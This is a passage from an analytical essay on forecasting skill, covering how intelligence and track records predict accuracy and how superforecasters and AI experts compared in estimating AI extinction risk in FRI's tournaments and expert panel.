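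The participants averaged a Brier score of 0.15, compared with about 0.27 for someone who gave every answer the same probability. Some were consistently better than others, and their lead lasted too long to be luck. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the best stayed ahead by about half a standard deviation for the rest of the two years.

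Participants took about two hours of tests before they started forecasting. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with a higher value on that variable made more accurate forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence | 0.23 |
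| All the intelligence tests combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Number of questions attempted | -0.07 |

The figure for numeracy is probably too low, because the test had only three questions and at least 86% of participants got each one right.

With a correlation of 0.22, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen participants was more accurate about 57% of the time. This correlation is for accuracy averaged over many questions. Luck matters far more on a single question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction. The published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.06 for one question. (Participants' average scores varied only 0.29 times as much as scores on one question, and 0.22 × 0.29 is about 0.06.) The more intelligent person would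 then do better on that question about 52% of the time.

The correlation would probably be higher in the general population. Everyone in the tournament had at least a bachelor's degree, and they did almost as well on the cognitive reflection test as students at MIT. If their ability varied half as much as the public's, correcting for restricted range would raise the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.41.

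Updating forecasts had the strongest link with accuracy, but mainly because people who revised were using later news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the effects of intelligence and political knowledge remained. More intelligent people also revised more often, which explains part of their advantage.

The researchers assigned people to teamwork and training at random, so these are the only measures in the table whose effects they could establish by experiment. Teamwork improved accuracy more than training did. Intelligence still predicted accuracy among people with the same training and working arrangement.

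Scores on Raven's matrices correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50. Practice seems to have narrowed the gap between more and less intelligent forecasters, though the later questions may have depended less on reasoning. If less intelligent people caught up by learning how their forecasts turned out, intelligence should matter most on questions where nobody gets that feedback, such as whether AI will cause human extinction.

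### Intelligence compared with a track record

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied a later IARPA tournament. In 2018, 326 volunteers answered questions about world politics and economics, and in 2019 the researchers hired 547 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Intelligence predicted accuracy in both groups, with individual tests correlating with accuracy at 0.15 to 0.20 among the volunteers and at about 0.3 among the paid workers. Open-mindedness predicted accuracy less well. Its correlation was 0.15 among the volunteers and zero among the paid workers, for whom the questionnaire gave very inconsistent scores.

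The researchers also tried to predict who would do well on later questions. Intelligence, thinking style, knowledge, age, sex and education together explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between the volunteers. Adding people's results and activity on 80 earlier questions raised this to 57%. Track record was already the better predictor after 20 questions had closed.

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than 40 measures for identifying good forecasters and sorted them into five kinds. They then compared how well many of these measures predicted accuracy among 515 people who had worked alone in the first IARPA tournament. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. When a measure was based on the forecasts themselves, they calculated it from one half and tested it on the other.

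| Kind of predictor | Example | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Standardised Brier score | 0.74 |
| Agreement with others | Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | Revising in small steps | 0.45 |
| | Revising often | 0.32 |
| Disposition | Fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| | Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge | 0.10 |
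| | Having an advanced degree | about 0 |
| | Rating oneself an expert | 0 |

Intelligence adds little to a prediction of someone's forecasting accuracy when their past accuracy is already known. Past accuracy alone explains 54.8% of the variance in accuracy (0.74²), and intelligence alone explains about 7% (0.27²). Together they explain about 55.3%, only half a percentage point more than past accuracy alone, if intelligence predicts both halves of the questions equally well. Atanasov and Himmelstein also used a statistical method that drops predictors that contribute too little, and it dropped intelligence once past accuracy was available. Intelligence may still help people forecast, but their track record already reflects that help.

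Closeness to the crowd's average forecast is a useful measure because researchers can calculate it before the outcome is known. It works because the average is usually more accurate than most individual forecasts. A related measure, intersubjective accuracy, is how well a person predicts other forecasters' answers. Both can fail when most people are wrong, because a lone forecaster who is right will be far from the crowd.

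In a 2005 study of political experts, Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, judged probabilities better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. But in the IARPA data, whether people described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs was not significantly related to their accuracy.

### A one-hour test

A forecasting track record takes months to build, but Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues developed a test that takes an hour (*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, 2024). Scores on it explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. The top 20% of people who took it forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. However, a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile, so selecting only high scorers would miss many people with excellent records.

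In one part of the test, people do reasoning tasks, and in the other they forecast real events. According to *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, they answer each forecasting question with five estimates of a future quantity in rising order, from a figure it will probably exceed to one it will probably stay below. Nobody can score these answers until the real figure is known.

Part of the 75% comes from using forecasts to predict other forecasts, because the test includes forecasting questions, so it doesn't measure how well reasoning ability alone predicts forecasting. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the same research project, reports results for the reasoning tasks alone. Scores on about 20 tasks correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.7 among 170 people who joined through Facebook, and at 0.67 in a second study with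 1,194 people. A correlation of 0.67 means the scores explained about 45% of the variance in accuracy.

The correlation of 0.67 is three times the 0.22 that Mellers and colleagues found. Unlike theirs, the newer studies did not require a degree, but that probably explains only part of the difference. If ability had varied half as much among the 1,194 people, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.41, still well above 0.22. The longer set of tests would also have measured ability more precisely. The forecasting questions probably mattered as well. Participants had to predict quantities that change over time, which is rather like the number-series test, where people work out how a sequence continues. And anyone who rushed through the study would have done badly on both the tests and the forecasts, which raises the correlation for reasons unrelated to ability.

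Some reasoning skills predicted accuracy even among people of equal general intelligence. One was sensitivity to base rates, meaning how often something happens in general. Another was Bayesian reasoning, the skill of changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 1% of governments fall in a given month. Mass protests occur in 90% of the months when a government falls and in 9% of other months. If protests have just broken out, what is the chance that the government falls this month? By Bayes' rule it is

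(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%.

Someone who ignores the base rate might say 90%. Intelligent people can make this mistake too, which may be why general intelligence tests don't fully measure forecasting skill.

Merkle and colleagues wanted to find out which tasks were worth the time. They designed an adaptive procedure, like those used in some university entrance exams, that estimates a person's level after each task and then chooses the task that should reveal most about someone at that level. When they tried it on data they already had, it gave nearly everyone the tasks in a similar order, so a fixed list would work almost as well. Five or six short tasks, taking 17 minutes in total, correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the full set, which took 103 minutes.

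A task on denominator neglect was among the best predictors of forecasting accuracy, with a correlation of more than 0.5. People show denominator neglect when they treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. This error could also distort estimates of AI extinction risk when a survey asks for them in the form "1 in X".

The tasks revealed more about weak forecasters than about strong ones, so they are better for finding people whose forecasts deserve little weight than for choosing between two capable people. Most prominent participants in the AI risk debate would probably do well on them.

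### Predicting one's own survival

None of these studies shows that intelligence itself makes people more accurate. More intelligent people might be more accurate because they try harder, for example, or have had a better education. Dawson, a professor at the University of Bath, used genetic data to investigate whether intelligence itself is the cause in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025).

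The study used a nationally representative sample of 3,946 people over 50 in England, who had estimated their chance of living to a certain age, such as 75. Dawson compared their estimates with actuarial figures, which are based on how long people actually live. On average, people gave themselves a 59% chance, while the actuarial figure was 66%. Errors were nearly 20% smaller for each additional standard deviation of IQ, according to PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*. More intelligent people's estimates also varied less from one occasion to another.

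Dawson then used Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic inheritance as a natural experiment because chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants a child inherits. Some variants are linked to slightly higher IQ. If people with more of these variants also make smaller errors, intelligence may be the reason. To estimate the effect, a researcher divides the difference in errors by the difference in IQ. For instance, if the variants raise IQ by 0.2 standard deviations and reduce errors by 0.6 percentage points, one standard deviation of IQ should reduce errors by 3 percentage points.

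The method depends on three assumptions:

1. The variants really do predict IQ.
2. The variants have no connection with other causes of accuracy, such as ancestry or upbringing.
3. The variants affect accuracy only through IQ.

Researchers can easily check that the variants predict IQ. The assumption about upbringing is harder to defend, because parents who pass on these variants also raise the children and may give them a better education. The variants might also affect accuracy through health, which would break the third assumption. Most people in the study underestimated their chances of survival, so if the variants improve health, people who have them would feel healthier, give higher estimates and come closer to the actuarial figures, even if they were no better at judging probabilities.

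Dawson found that the variants predicted smaller errors. A supplementary analysis allows for the variants having a small effect that doesn't pass through IQ, but nobody knows how large that effect actually is. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, Dawson says only that lower cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to biased assessments.

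The comparison with actuarial figures can also mislead, because those figures are averages that include healthy people. Someone with a serious illness may correctly give a low chance of survival and still appear to be wrong. But the study's great advantage over the tournaments is that its participants did not sign up because they liked forecasting.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-run questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test with questions only about future events, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. Expert forecasters then beat the best language model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on the same test.

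Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, criticises the part of the test that uses prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters see the market price before they answer. Of the 527 forecasters in the test by August 2026, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it. On those questions, a forecaster could therefore outscore most others by copying the price.

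In a comparison that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters and ten AI bots tied statistically.

Models became much better at reasoning between 2024 and 2026, so their improvement at forecasting fits the idea that ability improves accuracy. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning, since developers may also have given their bots better access to news or better instructions. A good record on questions that resolve within months also doesn't show that language models were right to put existential risk from AI at about 10% in Kauk's survey.

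### Distant, unprecedented and very unlikely events

Most questions in the IARPA tournament were about events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Many people think the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is far below 10%.

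There is a little evidence that forecasting skill carries over to longer periods. Tetlock's political experts made some forecasts for up to five years ahead, and he measured their calibration, or how closely the probabilities they gave matched how often the events happened. Calibration on short-term questions correlated with calibration on long-term ones at 0.53. Dawson's participants often forecast more than five years ahead. For example, a 60-year-old who estimates the chance of reaching 75 is making a 15-year forecast. But that forecaster has seen many people grow old and die, and can look up how many 60-year-olds reach 75.

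Atanasov and Himmelstein considered how the organisers of a hypothetical tournament on existential risk, with some questions lasting 100 years, could identify good forecasters. They expected past accuracy to be of little use at first, because so few questions would have closed. They thought agreement with other forecasters would be the most useful measure and intelligence tests would be moderately useful. Nobody can yet check these expectations against century-long questions.

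It is less clear whether the skill carries over to events without precedent. Sensitivity to base rates helps only when a usable base rate exists. Someone estimating the risk of AI extinction could look at how often species die out, how often new technologies cause disasters, or how often past predictions of doom came true. These give very different starting points, and none of the tests measures how well a person chooses among them.

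For very unlikely events, scores hardly distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. If one person gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens, their average Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a negligible difference. The probability of that outcome is about 37% if the first person is right and 90% if the second is. By Bayes' rule, it would therefore multiply the odds that the second person is right rather than the first by only about 2.5, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten.

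## Comparing superforecasters with AI experts

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction from AI, but superforecasters have scored well on other questions, and they typically consider that outcome much less likely than AI experts do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had both groups answer the same questions. Three years later it checked which group had been more accurate on the questions with known answers.

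### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). (Some accounts give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk.) The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

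The tournament had four stages and 59 questions, many of them with several dates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts for another round of debate. Participants still gave individual forecasts after that, so they didn't have to adopt their group's view.

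It is hard to reward people for accurate forecasts of human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the worry that, because nobody can collect a prize after extinction, someone who cared only about the money should answer 0%. FRI therefore offered participants money for accurate forecasts of nearer events, such as a small pandemic, and for written arguments that persuaded others. On questions that reached beyond 2030, it also offered money for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

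The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe in this sense, so it is not the same as an existential catastrophe. A permanent loss of control to AI in which nobody died would count as neither. These are the median estimates for AI, as Rose Hadshar and FRI report them:

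| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The figures of 6% and 1% that people sometimes quote instead are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, although Ezra Karger gave them for AI in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

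The groups disagreed less about how AI compares with other dangers. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share. They would therefore give similar advice on which risk to work on, but not on whether to halt AI development.

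### Who the experts were

FRI's analysts classified people as experts by their publications and work history, which is a loose standard. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most of the others, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, though, so other groups may have included better-qualified people.

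The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to come from circles that already worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the effective altruism forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI risk as a priority. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the paper quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's announcement of the results. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who found the subject most compelling.

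All this suggests that a more representative group of AI experts would have given a median below 3%. But the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was far larger and depended less on such circles, found a median of 5%. Its question was broader, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it unlikely that FRI's recruitment explains the whole gap between experts and superforecasters.

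### Predicting other people's forecasts

FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts. The idea is that people who can tell where the evidence points should also be able to predict what other careful people will conclude. There is some evidence that people who do well on this measure also make better short-run forecasts.

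Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy estimated lower risks of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The table compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Group | Median for AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29) | 3% |
| Top fifth of experts (5) | 0.24% |

If intersubjective accuracy reflects forecasting skill, this is evidence for the lower estimates. But it may partly reflect agreement with the crowd. Suppose Dana puts the risk at 0.4% and Emil puts it at 10%, and each assumes that others think much as they do. Dana will predict that the superforecasters' median is about 0.4%, which is almost exactly right, while Emil will predict 10%. Dana gets the better score whether the true risk is 0.01% or 50%.

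Superforecasters may also have done better on this measure because they knew each other personally. Hadshar and FRI report that superforecasters beat experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

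Agreement with the crowd can't be the whole explanation. If the score had just picked out the people closest to the crowd, the best-scoring superforecasters should have had a median near their group's 0.38%, but theirs was less than a quarter of that. Chance could account for some of the difference, since there were only 16 of them. The score also covered many questions, so a person could be near the crowd on most of them and far below it on AI extinction. The five experts are easier to explain, because experts who think like superforecasters are well placed to predict what superforecasters will say.

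### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. This result is based on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by 2025 (the total presumably counts a question once for each date it covered). They were about nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time.

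Both groups did far better than the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So the participants had some skill, whether it came from ability, practice, knowledge or effort.

But they did not beat two simple computer programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such programs. A program that gives every unlikely disaster a 0% chance gets a perfect score when none of them happens, but it would also have given 0% if the danger had been real.

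This makes the participants' failure to beat the programs less embarrassing, but it also makes the 38 questions a poor test of judgement about unprecedented events. Astral Codex Ten observes that the two groups largely agreed where there were good past data, for example on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an attack by AI. A test made up mostly of questions with good data would therefore be unlikely to distinguish between the two groups.

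The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the program that predicted no change, and no evidence that it beat the one that extended the trend. Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares. For AI extinction, pooling 88 superforecasters with 29 experts would give a median close to the superforecasters' simply because there are more of them.

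Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
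| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Within a year of the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of AI training costs also proved too low. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. According to a leak that Astral Codex Ten cites, OpenAI had already spent $63 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

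### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

FRI had hoped to use the 38 scored questions to judge whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. It divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on these questions and compared the groups' estimates of how likely various disasters were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

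The best short-run forecasters did not clearly lean towards high or low estimates, so someone who wants to defer to them can't tell whether to raise or lower their own.

The result fits an observation by one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, both with excellent records, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. As the reader admitted, these are a few hand-picked cases, and both communities have ties to people who worry about AI. Still, they show that good forecasters don't always arrive at a low estimate.

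If the calculation includes all 169 participants, the correlation of about zero has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96/√(169 - 3), or 0.15 in either direction. If the calculation for AI extinction includes only the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts in the table of medians, the margin is 0.18. For the 29 AI experts alone it would be about 0.37, so a fairly strong link between accuracy and worry in that group could easily have gone undetected.

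Noise makes the true margin wider. With only 38 questions, several of which concern the same surge in AI, luck has a large effect on each person's score. Suppose that the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the risk estimates a reliability of 0.6. A true correlation of 0.27 between skill and estimated risk would then show up as

0.27 × √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.15,

which is on the edge of what the tournament could detect. A correlation of 0.27 sounds small, and skill would explain only 7% of the variance in risk estimates. But those estimates differ enormously. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, forecasters two standard deviations above average in skill would typically give estimates about three and a half times as high as the average forecaster's, or three and a half times lower (10 to the power of 2 × 0.27 is about 3.5). So the tournament is good evidence that skilled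 forecasters don't lean overwhelmingly to one side. It can't rule out a lean that would matter to someone deciding whom to believe.

The result also provides little evidence about whether poor forecasters worry more or less about AI than good ones, because nearly everyone in the tournament was a much better forecaster than the public. The public's own estimates don't help much either, since they changed drastically with the question's format.

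The scoring also casts some doubt on intersubjective accuracy as a measure of forecasting skill. People who were good at predicting the other participants gave lower estimates of risk. If this was because they were better forecasters in general, people who were good at predicting real events should have given lower estimates too. The 38 questions showed no such pattern, though they may have been too few to detect a weak one. This makes it more likely that knowing or sharing the crowd's opinion explains part of the earlier finding.

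### Why waiting will not settle it

In principle, time should show whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate of AI extinction risk. In practice it will show almost nothing. Suppose that each group's risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from late 2022 to the end of 2100. The experts' figure then implies a 0.154% chance of extinction in the first four years, and the superforecasters' figure a 0.019% chance. Humanity has survived those four years, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of

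(1 - 0.00019) / (1 - 0.00154) ≈ 1.001.

Someone who was undecided between the two estimates in 2022 should now be about 50.03% confident in the lower one.

Both groups put very little of the risk before 2030 instead of spreading it evenly over the years. By their own figures, survival until then would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.0002. Even survival until 2100 would give a ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.7%.

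Humanity's survival is strong evidence only against forecasts that extinction is both likely and near. If one person gives a 50% chance of extinction by 2030 and another gives almost none, reaching 2031 will double the odds in favour of the second person's forecast. Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% chance within a decade, so surviving that decade would multiply the odds in favour of a near-zero estimate over his by only 1.11.

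### Should the AI questions count for more?

Superforecasters and experts tied overall across the 38 questions, but the experts did better on the four about AI. Forecasters' records on AI are presumably more useful for deciding whom to trust about AI than their records on other topics, such as the price of hydrogen.

Using Bayes' rule, we can compare two sets of forecasts by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of about 3.7 in the experts' favour. The ratios for the three benchmarks are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2, also in the experts' favour. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65, and someone who started at even odds that the experts understood AI better would become nearly certain of it.

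An overall accuracy score can hide such a difference. If the Olympiad had been a simple yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% would have earned a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% a score of 0.84. Both scores are very bad, and the gap between them barely changes an average over 38 questions. But the difference between a 2% chance and a 9% chance matters to someone who has to prepare for unlikely developments.

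The figure of 65 is far too high because the four outcomes were not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, and that one surprise raised all four results. If the four together provide only as much evidence as one typical outcome, the ratio is about 2.8 (the fourth root of 65). The right figure is between 2.8 and 65, and probably much closer to 2.8.

Choosing the questions after seeing the answers can also mislead. Someone who picked the climate questions instead would reach the opposite conclusion about experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than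 the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and AI was the field where progress was fast. Their success on the AI questions may partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own technology.

The most serious objection is that forecasting how capable AI will become is different from forecasting whether it will kill everyone. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as much, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the tournament's because only some participants answered. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Only about 20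 experts answered, so these ratios are rough, but disagreement about how soon AI will become powerful seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

Experts also give higher estimates than superforecasters for risks other than AI. They put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. That is nearly the same ratio as for AI, although language models' scores on mathematics tests have no bearing on the risk of nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. Even if AI experts understood AI progress better, that can't fully explain why experts in several fields give higher estimates of extinction.

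On balance, the AI questions deserve extra weight in deciding whom to believe about how fast AI will develop, but much less about how dangerous it will be. Somebody who thinks the superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of AI can use the superforecasters' own conditional forecast of 1% instead of 0.225%, which is still well below the experts' forecast.

The next batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). To avoid choosing questions after the answers are known, researchers could publish now how much weight they will give each 2030 question when comparing the two groups.

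### The expert panel since 2025

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and opinions about AI have changed since. FRI now runs roughly monthly surveys through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In the first three LEAP surveys, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to most questions. Where they differed, the experts expected more progress in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In 2022, the experts had also expected more progress. By spring 2026, most of the difference had disappeared.

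The clearest evidence comes from a question that FRI asked twice. Panellists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected ratings of people who answered both times:

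| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, closing roughly half of the gap between the two groups. The public barely moved. This would be expected if superforecasters revise mistaken views more quickly than other people, and frequent updating was one of the best predictors of accuracy in earlier tournaments. But the superforecasters also had more to revise because they started out expecting less.

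On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that by 2100 most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The median superforecaster also expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

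(A question about what the panel will agree on is really two questions, one about AI and one about the panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because it had misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind.)

All three groups may still be underestimating AI progress. In the spring survey they forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and their medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famously hard mathematics problems known as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one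 of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

People who expect more progress from AI aren't necessarily more worried about it. In the spring survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public, the group that expected the least progress.

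In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, AI experts and the public how likely AI is to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62%, and the public 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). So superforecasters are not generally complacent about AI. If they still differ from experts, it must be over much larger disasters.

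The same survey asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for a future in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
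|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The panel's experts gave a lower figure even for rapid progress, and their figure for slow progress is about the same as the superforecasters' 2.13% in 2022. The two studies probably recruited different kinds of experts, since experts in general are unlikely to have become less worried during four years in which AI repeatedly exceeded forecasts. The 2022 group was small and had ties to effective altruism, and it was probably unusually worried. If so, the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 was partly due to which experts were recruited.

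FRI's summary gives median forecasts for catastrophe only for experts. Superforecasters now expect about as much from AI as experts do, but the summary doesn't show whether they have also come to see about as much danger in it.

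## Why capable forecasters still disagree after debate

Superforecasters and AI experts debated each other for months in the 2022 tournament, but neither group persuaded the other much about AI extinction risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote criticisms of the tournament from both directions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Some people thought the sceptics knew too little about AI. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, who took part, noticed that team discussions declined as the tournament went on.

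Other people blamed the worried experts, saying they had talked mostly to each other and had not faced the best objections. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who saw no real machine learning experts in the tournament, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype. He was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

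If either criticism explained the disagreement, people's views should move closer together once they have had time to learn each other's arguments. FRI tested this in April and May 2023.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put AI extinction risk by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

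In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would probably not count as one.

The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

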